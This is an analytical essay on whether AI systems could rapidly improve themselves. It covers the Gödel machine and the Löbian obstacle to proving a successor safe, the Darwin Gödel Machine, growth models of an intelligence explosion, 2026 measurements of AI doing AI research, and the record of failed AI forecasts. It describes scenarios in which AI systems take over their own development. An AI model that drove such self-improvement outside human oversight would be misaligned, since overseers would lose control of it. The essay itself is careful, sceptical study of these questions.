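Supercompilation automatically rewrites a program as a faster one that does the same thing. For example, a supercompiler can turn a program that finds any word in a text into a faster one that finds a particular word. The new program finds exactly the same matches for that word, so the only gain is speed. Speed helps less than one might expect when the number of possibilities grows exponentially. If a reasoning program has ten options at every step, running it a thousand times as fast lets it search chains only three steps longer in the same time.

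Theorem proving could do more, because the system could design new algorithms and prove which ones would best achieve its goals. But the proofs would be about a mathematical model of the system and its environment. If the model leaves out something important, such as how people will react, a proof that an algorithm is best in the model doesn't show that the algorithm is useful in practice.

Goertzel suggests teaching a human-level CogPrime computer science and mathematics until it fully understands its own design, and thinks profound self-modification could follow fairly soon. His own team already had that knowledge and spent many years on the design without reaching human level. Adding a human-level system to the team, or thousands of fast copies of it, could certainly speed up the work. Whether this would lead to radical improvement depends on how hard the remaining problems are, which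 Goertzel doesn't estimate.

### The Gödel machine and Löb's theorem

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, is the most rigorous version of self-improvement by proof. The machine runs one program that interacts with the outside world and another that searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, code, environment and goal. If the search finds a proof that a particular rewrite of the code would achieve the goal better than leaving the code alone and searching further, the machine carries out the rewrite. The rewrite can even replace the proof searcher.

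Because the comparison includes the option of waiting for something better, Schmidhuber could prove that each rewrite is optimal relative to the axioms and the goal. The theorem is conditional and doesn't guarantee that any useful rewrite will ever have a proof. Nobody can prove, for instance, that adding a layer to a language model will make it a better scientist. A Gödel machine that considered only such changes would make no rewrites, so it would avoid bad ones but never improve. Chalmers noted in 2010 that nobody had implemented a Gödel machine and that using them to reach AI faced large practical obstacles.

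Another obstacle arises when a machine wants to build a successor that reasons as strongly as it does. Let $T$ be a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and write $\Box P$ for "$T$ proves $P$". Löb's theorem is:

$$\text{If } T \text{ proves } (\Box P \rightarrow P), \text{ then } T \text{ proves } P.$$

In other words, $T$ can prove "if $T$ proves $P$, then $P$ is true" only when it can prove $P$. If $T$ could prove this for every $P$, it could prove every statement, including false ones.

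Suppose that a machine reasons in $T$ and will switch on a successor only after proving that all the successor's actions will be safe. The successor also reasons in $T$ and takes an action only after proving it safe. The first machine can't examine every future action, but it could approve the successor if it could prove a general rule that whatever the successor proves safe is safe. By Löb's theorem, it can't prove this rule if $T$ is consistent. It can prove a similar rule for a successor that uses a weaker system, but the next successor's system must be weaker still, so each generation can prove less than the one before. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this "Löbian obstacle" in 2013.

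The obstacle limits what a machine can prove about its successors, but it doesn't limit how capable they can be. People work with colleagues as clever as themselves without proving that everything those colleagues believe is true. AI developers do much the same when they test a model before using it, without the guarantee a proof would provide.

### Testing instead of proving

Jenny Zhang and colleagues made this exchange explicitly in 2025 with the Darwin Gödel Machine. The program starts with one coding agent, built on a language model whose parameters stay fixed. It repeats four steps:

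1. Choose an agent from an archive, with a preference for agents that score well and have few descendants.
2. Have the agent study records of its failures and rewrite part of its own code.
3. Test the new agent on programming tasks.
4. Add the new agent to the archive if it still works and can still edit code.

The archive keeps mediocre agents as well as good ones, because a change that helps little at first may lead to something better. After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. Versions without the archive, or without agents that modified themselves, improved less.

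The best score among many agents can be partly luck. If 80 equally good agents each had a 50 percent chance of solving any of 200 tasks, the best of them would score about 58 percent. A gain of 30 points is far too large to be luck, so the improvement was real. But the agents improved their tools and working methods, such as how they edited files, while the underlying language model stayed the same. Better tools can improve a fixed model's results only up to a point. To continue, the process would have to produce better models too, which requires the expensive training runs and experiments of ordinary AI research.

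### When progress speeds up and when it fades

A simple growth model shows what would happen if AI systems took over all of that research. Let $S$ be the level of software, meaning how much useful work AI systems can do on a given amount of hardware, and let $R$ be all the research effort so far. Assume that

$$S = R^{\,r} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = S$$

in suitable units. By the first equation, research raises the level of software, with $r$ measuring how well it pays. By the second, better software supplies proportionally more research effort.

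To double $S$, researchers must multiply their cumulative effort by $2^{1/r}$. Each doubling therefore takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much work as the last, but the AI workforce doing it is twice as large. Dividing one by the other, each doubling takes

$$2^{\,1/r - 1}$$

times as long as the last. With $r = 1.2$ the factor is 0.89, so progress speeds up. With $r = 0.7$ it is 1.35, so progress slows down even though AI does all the work. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

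| | $r = 0.7$ | $r = 1$ | $r = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 8.1 months | 6 months | 5.3 months |
| Fifth doubling | 20 months | 6 months | 3.8 months |
| Tenth doubling | 87 months | 6 months | 2.1 months |
| Total for ten doublings | 27 years | 5 years | 3.1 years |

Full automation is therefore not enough for an explosion. In the table, a modest change in $r$ lengthens the process from three years to a generation.

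Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated $r$ from the history of three subfields of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) relies on these estimates. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They calculate that if $r$ stayed at these values and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half.

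That result also depends on the starting pace. If the first doubling takes six months, progress in the simple model reaches ten times its original pace after 19 months when $r$ is 1.9, but takes more than four years when $r$ is 1.2.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate $r$ differently. If progress has been steady, $r$ is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so $r$ is about 1, the border between speeding up and slowing down. But the published estimates of algorithmic progress that they list vary widely. If effort triples each year, these estimates imply the following values of $r$.

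| Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied $r$ | Time for each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 1.15 |
| 3 times | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 0.92 |
| 10 times | 2.10 | 0.70 |

The two lower rates cover only the first stage of training, while the two higher rates also include later improvements. The estimates differ enough that someone could choose a credible one to support the conclusion they prefer.

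### Why a curve to infinity is unlikely

With $r = 1.2$ and a first doubling of six months, infinitely many doublings would take 55 months. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects ability to become infinite. A model can describe part of a process well and fail later, as an exponential curve does for a population that runs out of food.

Ord also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time. Economists usually assume that the rate of progress is proportional to some power of the present level $A$, and any power above 1 makes $A$ infinite in a finite time. If the rate is proportional to $A \log A$ instead, growth still overtakes every exponential, but $A$ remains finite at all times. A forecaster who chooses a power as a convenient formula has therefore assumed that faster-than-exponential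 growth reaches infinity in a finite time.

The time each pass around the feedback loop takes matters even more. Ord calls this the generation time and proves that a curve can't shoot up to infinity unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. In the model with $r = 1.2$, the seventh doubling takes three months. Chan and colleagues report that large training runs can now take three months or more, so if every doubling needed a new run of that length, progress would stop accelerating at that point. Developers could avoid this by improving an existing model repeatedly or by making training more efficient, but nobody knows how far either method can go.

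Ord also points out that in most of these models, software improvement means the same work takes less computation, which gives a laboratory more AI researchers without making them more intelligent. He suggests calling this a "labour explosion". The researchers could also make their successors more intelligent, so real progress could be faster, but the equations don't describe that. They therefore can't show that a million competent AI researchers would produce one that surpasses the best people.

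### What limited computing power does

AI research needs researchers and computers to run their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10 percent of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If AI systems multiply the number of researchers while the number of chips stays the same, the researchers will have to wait to run their experiments.

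The growth model can include this. Suppose that with a fixed stock of chips, useful research effort grows only as the workforce to the power $a$. If $a$ is 0.5, a workforce 100 times as large does only ten times as much useful research. Each doubling of the software level then takes

$$2^{\,1/r - a}$$

times as long as the last. With $a = 0.5$, the factor is 1.26 for $r = 1.2$ and 1.02 for $r = 1.9$. Progress would slow down even with the highest of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates.

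The value of $a$ is illustrative, and nobody has measured the real one. Cunningham and colleagues describe an inconclusive attempt by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu to estimate how well labour can replace experiments. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that an explosion driven by software alone is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but remains possible if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Scaling laws have successfully predicted the behaviour of large models from small ones, though the mistakes in the Chinchilla constants show that such predictions can have large errors. The formula above also omits the fact that more efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs.

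Some algorithms may improve results only in very large models. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms raise ability only if there is enough training compute to use them. A large number of AI researchers could then invent excellent methods and see little benefit until someone built more data centres.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, reply that AI can also help produce the chips and the money. In their simulation, full automation of software research and only 5 percent automation in other sectors led to infinite growth within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't change this result if automation spreads fast enough. This reply weakens the objection from fixed compute, but factories and power stations take years to build, so growth would be much slower than the software argument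 suggested.

### How much AI research AI did in 2026

Anthropic's internal measurements show AI doing a rapidly growing share of the company's research and coding. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic's index of the research that its model Claude leads, with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. The share of the company's approved code written by AI rose from a few percent in January 2025 to more than 80 percent in May 2026.

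A large share of the work can bring a small increase in speed. If AI did 26 percent of the research in no time at all and people did the rest as slowly as before, the whole would go only

$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.26} \approx 1.35$$

times as fast. AI also helps people with the remaining 74 percent, so the true figure may be higher. Even so, Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration. That is compatible with METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up.

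OpenAI's evidence for its "research intern" likewise comes from the company's own measurements. In July, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute spent on running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. This shows that the company finds the agents worth running, but it measures the compute used for research, not the results. A 100-fold increase also means little without the starting share, which could have been tiny.

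Outside tests are rarer, and their results are less favorable. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original researchers rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to give a reliable success rate, but they show that an agent can run experiments competently and still fail to produce research that a specialist would accept.

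Other results are more favourable. Chan and colleagues describe an automated system that generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for the models of 2025. But GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks from OpenAI's research that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

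### Is the feedback strong enough?

None of these figures measures the feedback itself, meaning how much a better AI system speeds up work on the next one. Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score:

1. Each extra point on the index has taken roughly 15 percent more effective compute.
2. If the amount of compute stays fixed, better algorithms must supply the whole gain.
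3. With $r = 1$, maintaining the pace of progress takes about 15 percent more research effort for each such gain.
4. Therefore progress will accelerate by itself if each extra point makes AI add more than 15 percent to research effort.

The index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. Early in that period, studies found no clear benefit from AI in software engineering. By the end, Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. The average gain per point is therefore

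$$\frac{\ln 4}{16} \approx 9\%$$

which is well below the threshold. To reach it, the staff would have had to become about twelve times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues consider even the fourfold figure very likely too high. Another survey, by METR, found that technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would give only 4 percent per point. Increases in productivity also overstate the growth of research effort, because experiments and other inputs don't multiply along with the staff.

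But the comparison could also be wrong in the other direction. If $r$ is 1.9 rather than 1, the threshold falls to about 8 percent, and the 9 percent estimate exceeds it. The gain per point may also have increased recently, which the average wouldn't show. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, the gain per point would be 17 percent. Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is getting stronger, and two of them call the calculation "very loose" in a research note for METR (2026). They can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

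Chan and colleagues likewise conclude that productivity gains haven't reached the threshold but are probably approaching it. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so it isn't independent confirmation. The paper's distinguished co-authors add their expert judgement that a possible explosion deserves preparation, but they don't claim to have shown that one will happen.

Watching for faster progress can't settle whether AI research has become self-amplifying either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the feedback to an epidemic, with a reproduction number that is above 1 when each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size. AI research could become self-amplifying before the acceleration is visible, just as an epidemic can be growing before anyone notices it. Progress could also be very fast merely because companies are spending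 more, in the same way that many people can fall ill from one contaminated well without infecting each other.

### From AI research to other fields

Even a strong feedback loop might produce systems that are superhuman only at AI research. Chalmers saw this problem in 2010 and restated his argument without assuming a single quantity called intelligence. The new version needs one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and the ones people care about. If better programmers are also better scientists, both abilities will grow rapidly together, but otherwise the systems will improve only at programming.

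Cunningham and colleagues model this distinction by separating narrow abilities, which improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow abilities. They consider a near-term acceleration more likely in easily checked work, such as software and mathematics, than across all fields. Narrow progress could still spread. For example, a system trying to improve its benchmark scores might discover a way to learn from much less data, which would help in almost every field.

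Progress within AI research can also come in a temporary burst. Suppose a program spends half its running time on a part that AI can improve and half on a part that it can't. Making the first part a thousand times as fast only about doubles the speed of the whole program. A developer who extrapolated from the early gains would expect a much larger speedup.

### Experiments and missing knowledge

Some critics argue that progress depends less on intelligence than on facts that nobody has yet. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models a researcher who must choose which hypotheses to test. With probability $\beta$ the researcher picks the best one available, and otherwise picks at random. If a fraction $f$ of the hypotheses are productive, a researcher with a high value $\beta_1$ makes discoveries faster than one with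 a low value $\beta_0$ by a factor of

$$\frac{\beta_1 + (1-\beta_1) f}{\beta_0 + (1-\beta_0) f}$$

For values of 0.9 and 0.1, the better researcher is 1.7 times as fast when half the hypotheses are productive and 8.3 times as fast when only one in a hundred is. The speedup cannot exceed 0.9/0.1, or 9. The length of each experiment also sets a minimum on how long the research takes. In Luuk's simulations, a researcher who always chose the best hypothesis needed 9.4 units of time in a digital field and 902 in a physical one, where each test took 100 times as long.

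The limit of nine comes from the assumption that an ordinary researcher picks the best hypothesis one time in ten. If the true figure were one in a thousand, the same formula would allow a factor of 900. Luuk also assumes that intelligence affects only the choice among existing hypotheses. Real scientists sometimes invent a quicker test, learn several things from one experiment or find the answer in old data. But the model captures well the fact that intelligence cannot make a five-year clinical trial finish in a week.

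Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that friction within AI research slows self-improvement. As companies add more agents, more of the work is repetition, so models may become central to AI development while progress stays closer to linear than explosive.

Luuk accepts that the bottleneck is weaker for purely digital work, and much of AI research is digital. An agent can change a training program and often see the result the same day. The objection is therefore weaker against automated AI research than against the step from AI research to fields like medicine, where Chan and colleagues also expect feedback to be slower and more expensive.

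Slow experiments hold people back too, so a system could surpass doctors and biologists without running experiments any faster. If it chose the right drug trial nine times out of ten, when the best human scientists managed one in ten, it would be superhuman at choosing trials even if every trial still took five years. The slow trials would limit how quickly it could transform medicine. A developer would still have to explain how the system could learn to choose so well from such slow feedback.

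## Weighing past predictions and combining the evidence

AI forecasters also get slow feedback, since a prediction of human-level AI in twenty years takes twenty years to check. But researchers have made such predictions since 1955, and enough of the dates have passed to show which premises failed.

### Dartmouth and the size of the machine

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) started from the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wrote that "the major obstacle is not lack of machine capacity" but people's inability to write programs that took full advantage of the machines they had. They did allow that the computers of the day might be too slow and have too little memory for many of the brain's higher functions.

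That premise turned out to be wrong. A language model the size of Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each, takes up about 15 million times the memory of the IBM 701. Such a model learned the patterns of English from text, without anyone writing a precise description of the language. The conjecture itself may still be true, but it concerns what is possible in principle and gave no reason to expect quick progress.

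Armstrong and colleagues think the Dartmouth proposal would have seemed the most reliable estimate available at the time. Its organisers had divided the problem into sensible parts and were used to solving hard problems by starting with simple models, and one of them had designed the IBM 701. Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in AI, began attacking the field's optimism in 1965, and much of his criticism turned out to be right. Expertise and a careful plan are good reasons to trust a forecast, but in this case they would have led people to trust the wrong one.

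### Simon's step from easy problems to hard ones

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had working programs to point to. In November 1957, Simon gave a talk to a meeting of operations researchers that appeared in print as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reproduces its four predictions for the next ten years:

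- A computer will be the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it.
- A computer will discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
- A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements.

When a professor asked about the chess prediction four decades later, Simon (1998), in *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, suggested reading the whole article to understand the reasons for it. The article gave engineering reasons. One program could prove mathematical theorems, another had learned to tell the letter O from A, and others designed small electric motors or played a fair game of checkers. Simon admitted that successful examples were "still very few", but he believed he and his colleagues had the elements of a general theory of problem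 solving.

Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline and with vastly more computing power than he had. Simon's argument failed at the step from easy problems to hard ones. In a study for Open Philanthropy of past forecasts, Muehlhauser (2016) quotes a historian who concluded that the early techniques worked only on carefully simplified problems in restricted areas. Many of the pioneers also believed that understanding great chess would mean understanding the core of human thought. Deep Blue refuted this belief, because it played better than anyone alive but could do almost nothing else.

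Critics often quote another of Simon's forecasts, from 1960, that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant anything like human-level AI, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep an advantage in rough physical work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. That context softens Simon's forecast about jobs, but it doesn't weaken his technical claim, which was wrong. A person can have an economic advantage in work that a machine is also able to do.

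I. J. Good's forecast had a similar weakness. In 1962, he argued that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby for many times the money, and one with that of the baby Newton for slightly more. He guessed that this would happen by 1978, and in 1970 he moved the date to 1994, give or take ten years. Good had no measure of how far apart the lizard, the baby and the baby Newton were. Developers who count orders of magnitude today face the same difficulty when they extrapolate from a student's level to an expert's.

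### Cyc and the crossover that didn't come

The developers of Cyc gave a date and a quantity for the point at which their system would start to learn mostly by itself. Douglas Lenat had earlier written programs that made promising discoveries and then ran out of new ones. According to a sympathetic account on Overcoming Bias, he concluded that AI systems learn slowly mainly because they know so little, so people should enter knowledge by hand until a system knows enough to ask questions, read and learn for itself. In 1984, Lenat started building a hand-entered store of common-sense knowledge.

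By the late 1980s, Cyc had about half a million entries. The team expected it to have about 5 million by mid-1990 and about 50 million by the end of 1994. At roughly that point, they predicted, it would make economic sense to let Cyc learn mostly on its own and from online texts.

Lenat's *CYC* (1995) reported about a million handcrafted axioms after a person-century of work. Entries and axioms may not be the same unit, but even a generous conversion leaves a large shortfall. Some twenty years into the project, *Knowledge Begets Knowledge*, by Witbrock, Matuszek and colleagues, reported that Cyc knew enough to help add to its own knowledge, but still described the work as steps towards assisted knowledge acquisition. An essay on neonvagabond.xyz puts the eventual total at about 30 million assertions, after $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work.

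These figures allow a rough test of the crossover. The project had produced about 10,000 axioms per person-year by 1995, and averaged about 15,000 over its whole life. If Cyc had begun to learn mostly by itself, the average should have risen far more.

Lenat expected that enough hand-entered knowledge would enable a system to acquire the rest by reading, and this premise failed. Language models later learned a great deal from online text, as he thought a machine could, but they started without any hand-entered facts, so he was wrong about what a machine needed first. OpenCog's developers also missed their dates, but they never set a threshold as clear as Cyc's.

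### The 2012 study and its spreadsheet error

Judging how forecasters do in general takes more than a few famous cases. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examines a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, for example by taking the midpoint of a range. The dates were often fifty years apart. But 21 of 62 expert predictions (34 percent) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, as did 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39 percent). The 15 predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern.

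Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the theory fit the data poorly. Their main conclusion, which many people repeated, was that expertise did not make AI timelines more accurate.

*Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace 2016) traces the paper's classification of experts to a misread spreadsheet. The public data had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. It did have a column for "expert authority", one of several ways a person might have reached a prediction, and Armstrong and Sotala (2012) treated the 62 predictions with that label as the expert ones. An AI researcher who gave reasons for a prediction could therefore count as a non-expert, as Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter did. The "experts" included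 Brad Darrach, a journalist who in 1970 quoted Marvin Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. According to Muehlhauser, Minsky denied saying it.

Five people, including Good and Hans Moravec, were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake, and Armstrong regrouped the predictions by the forecaster's field.

| Forecasters | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
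|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ considerably, although the numbers are small. AGI researchers were the most optimistic, perhaps because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it. Neither the table nor the original comparison shows who was right, since two groups can give the same dates and both be accurate. Somebody who says "in twenty years" every year will eventually be right, but we can't tell when from the earlier failures.

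Armstrong and colleagues repeated the faulty finding in their 2014 paper. Their tools for analysing predictions don't depend on it, and neither does Shanteau's research on expertise, which still gives good reason to distrust dates based on judgement alone.

### What people assume about technological history

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, doubt that technical expertise could settle the question. They argue that people who expect AI to transform society and those who don't disagree mainly about three things that science can't prove: whether intelligence can be non-biological, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether technological progress will accelerate, stay steady or stagnate. Justifying a belief that AGI is near requires a favourable answer to all three.

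Their history includes a failed prediction by the historian Henry Adams. He noticed that coal extraction kept doubling and extended the pattern to technology and then to thought. In 1909, he predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or earlier. Fisher and Severini also criticise the philosopher Nick Bostrom for relying on expert surveys in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. About 68 percent of the respondents came from conferences run by the surveys' creators, so the results may largely reflect what one community already believed.

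This critique most weakens arguments like Ray Kurzweil's, which extend a single curve from the Big Bang to a fusion of human and machine intelligence in the 2040s. It weakens a forecast for March 2028 less, because OpenAI needs only enough progress in the next year and a half, not indefinite exponential growth. Fisher and Severini cite an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years. At that rate, it would fall by only about 8 percent before OpenAI's deadline, although good ideas in AI may run out faster than in other fields.

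### Forecasts that were too cautious

Sceptics have made bad extrapolations as well. Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil, prefers S-shaped curves, which level off. In 2005, he fitted one to internet use and expected use to settle at around 72 percent. Fisher and Severini put American internet use at about 92 percent and still rising.

Forecasts of when AI would succeed at specific tasks have been both too early and too late. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares predicted dates with the dates on which AI systems succeeded.

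| Task | Predicted | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Write Python code for standard algorithms, such as sorting a list | 2026 | 2021 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2022 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2022 |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2022 |
| Beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | Not by the time of the article |
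| Fold laundry as well as the best people | 2021 | Not by the time of the article |

Systems that could program and answer open-ended questions arrived years earlier than forecast, while systems that could do laundry and play a children's game arrived late, so optimism alone doesn't explain the errors. The forecasters misjudged which tasks would be hard for machines. The Dartmouth organisers had made the same kind of mistake when they judged a task's difficulty for machines by its difficulty for people.

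Large revisions also show how uncertain the earlier dates were. Sarma and colleagues report that the median predicted date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between two surveys taken a year apart. Although AI researchers learned a lot that year, such a large shift means the earlier date was too imprecise to use for planning.

AI 2027 erred in the other direction, predicting slightly too fast a pace on the measure its creators favoured. It appeared in April 2025, and the time horizon it forecast for the end of that year arrived in early 2026. Progress therefore took about ten to twelve months instead of nine, roughly 75 to 90 percent of the predicted pace. The scenario's general picture of companies using AI agents to speed up their own research describes 2026 fairly well. It does much worse in Ramez Naam's comparison with real work, and nobody can yet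 judge its most dramatic part, in which AI systems take over the research and progress accelerates sharply.

### What old failures say about a new argument

All 15 predictions in the 2012 database whose dates had passed were wrong. We would see the same failures whether human-level AI is five years away or five hundred, because people would not still be debating whether it was coming if it had already arrived.

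The famous failed predictions also give a distorted picture of what experts believed. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, only 27 percent expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, while 32 percent chose 20 to 50 years and 42 percent chose more than 50. The last group was the largest, and it was right that such machines would take more than 50 years.

The record is most useful for comparing premises. Hardly anyone now argues that a computer with 73,728 bits of memory is nearly enough, so we can learn little about OpenAI's plan from the Dartmouth failure. Simon's failure is much more relevant, because a developer who infers success in open-ended research from success on short, checkable tasks is taking the same kind of step. Cyc's is too, because anyone who predicts that AI systems will soon take over their own improvement is also predicting a crossover. They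 should have to state what measurement would show that it had begun.

Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish goals that need only "grind" from goals that need insight. Managers can often estimate how long a large amount of known work will take, but mathematicians rarely try to predict when somebody will prove the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody knows which idea is missing. A developer who names a date for AGI therefore has to show that the remaining work is mostly grind. Scaling laws support the claim that lowering loss is mostly grind, but the unexplained differences between tasks suggest that some insights may still be missing.

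A reader can start with the record of past predictions and adjust the estimate for specific evidence. Suppose a reader gives bold AI forecasts a 10 percent chance of coming true, or odds of 1 to 9. The developer then presents a result that would be five times as likely if the forecast were true as if it were false. The odds become 5 to 9, or about 36 percent. The numbers are invented, but they show why a reader who knows the record is poor should ask for strong evidence and still take it into account.

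### A structured case for OpenAI's goal

A structured case sets out a claim, the premises it needs, the evidence for each premise and what would defeat it. One example is the claim that by 31 March 2028 OpenAI will have an automated researcher that passes the test proposed earlier, in which judges compare its work on 20 open problems with a human team's. The probabilities in the table are illustrative, and each one assumes that all the steps above it have succeeded.

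| Step | Evidence for it | What would defeat it | Favourable | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. OpenAI continues the work at full scale until the deadline | Heavy spending on computing power across the industry | Investors withdraw, or OpenAI stops for safety reasons | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 2. Its agents can complete month-long research tasks that a computer can check | METR's trend, which reaches a working month in 2027 | Success on OpenAI's own long tasks stops rising | 0.8 | 0.4 |
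| 3. They also make good judgements that no program can score, such as which experiment is worth running | Anthropic's comparison of its model's research decisions with people's | Specialists keep rejecting the agents' papers | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 4. OpenAI turns these abilities into a system that passes the test in time | OpenAI announced its "research intern" on schedule, by its own measurements | Judges prefer the human team on 11 or more problems | 0.9 | 0.6 |

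The probability of the claim is the product of the four steps:

$$0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 \approx 0.52$$

$$0.7 \times 0.4 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 \approx 0.08$$

The two readers' answers differ by a factor of six, although they don't disagree wildly about any single step. Both sets of numbers are estimates, and the truth could lie outside both. But the table shows where further evidence would help most. If the sceptic accepted the favourable figure for step 2 and kept their other figures, their answer would double to 0.17. Making the same change to step 1 instead would raise it only to 0.11. The two readers should therefore examine results on long research tasks before evidence about investors.

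They can also revise one figure without reconsidering everything else. If OpenAI announced that it was abandoning the project, the figure for step 1 would fall to zero, and so would the product of all the steps, regardless of what METR had measured. If specialists began to accept most of the agents' papers, the figure for step 3 would rise, and the figure for step 4 probably would too.

### Mistakes in combining the evidence

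The probability of each step should assume that the earlier steps have succeeded, but it is easy to multiply the steps as if they were independent. Suppose the sceptic puts the chance that AI agents will have good research judgement by 2028 at 0.5. That figure includes the cases in which agents can't even complete long tasks. The sceptic might put good judgement at 0.9 if agents can complete long tasks and at about 0.23 if they can't, which averages out to 0.5 given a 0.4 chance that they can. Step 3 should use 0.9, which raises the product from 0.08 to 0.15. Goertzel's fourteen claims are linked in a similar way.

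A critic can also make almost any forecast look improbable by splitting it into more steps. If they split a step with a probability of 0.9 into three and give each part 0.9 out of habit, the step's estimated probability falls to 0.73, even though nobody has found a new obstacle.

Multiplying the steps of one plan also leaves out other ways to reach the same result. OpenAI might not need agents that can manage a month-long project if it can divide the project into day-long pieces and have many agents check and combine them. Suppose that the sceptic gives this and every other route together a 10 percent chance of passing the test when the four-step route fails. The total becomes

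$$0.084 + 0.916 \times 0.10 \approx 0.18$$

which is more than twice the original figure. The 10 percent must already allow for problems that would block every route, such as a decision to stop. Cyc shows why alternatives deserve a place in the calculation. Its route to machines that learn by reading failed, and other researchers got there with neural networks.

The opposite error is to count one piece of evidence several times. The growth of training compute, higher benchmark scores and longer time horizons all depend heavily on how much companies spend, but a developer may cite them as three separate reasons to believe a forecast. If the starting odds are again 1 to 9, and each trend is three times as likely if the forecast is true as if it is false, three independent trends would raise the odds to 27 to 9, a probability of 75 percent. If the trends only reflect the same spending, they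 count once, and the odds rise to 3 to 9, a probability of 25 percent.

Forecasters can be just as dependent on one another. Sarma and colleagues observe that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. They treat this agreement as a stronger signal than any one method gives, but warn that the methods share important limitations. Survey respondents and prediction-market traders see the same benchmark results and the same computing-power models. Muehlhauser found that about 70 percent of the individual forecasts in a well-known collection came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012.

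A reader can check whether two trends are separate evidence by asking what would happen to one if the cause of the other disappeared. If spending stopped growing, training compute would level off and time horizons would probably lengthen more slowly, so the two trends are partly the same evidence. A blind comparison of an agent's research with a human team's would add more, because greater spending doesn't guarantee that specialists will prefer the agent's work.
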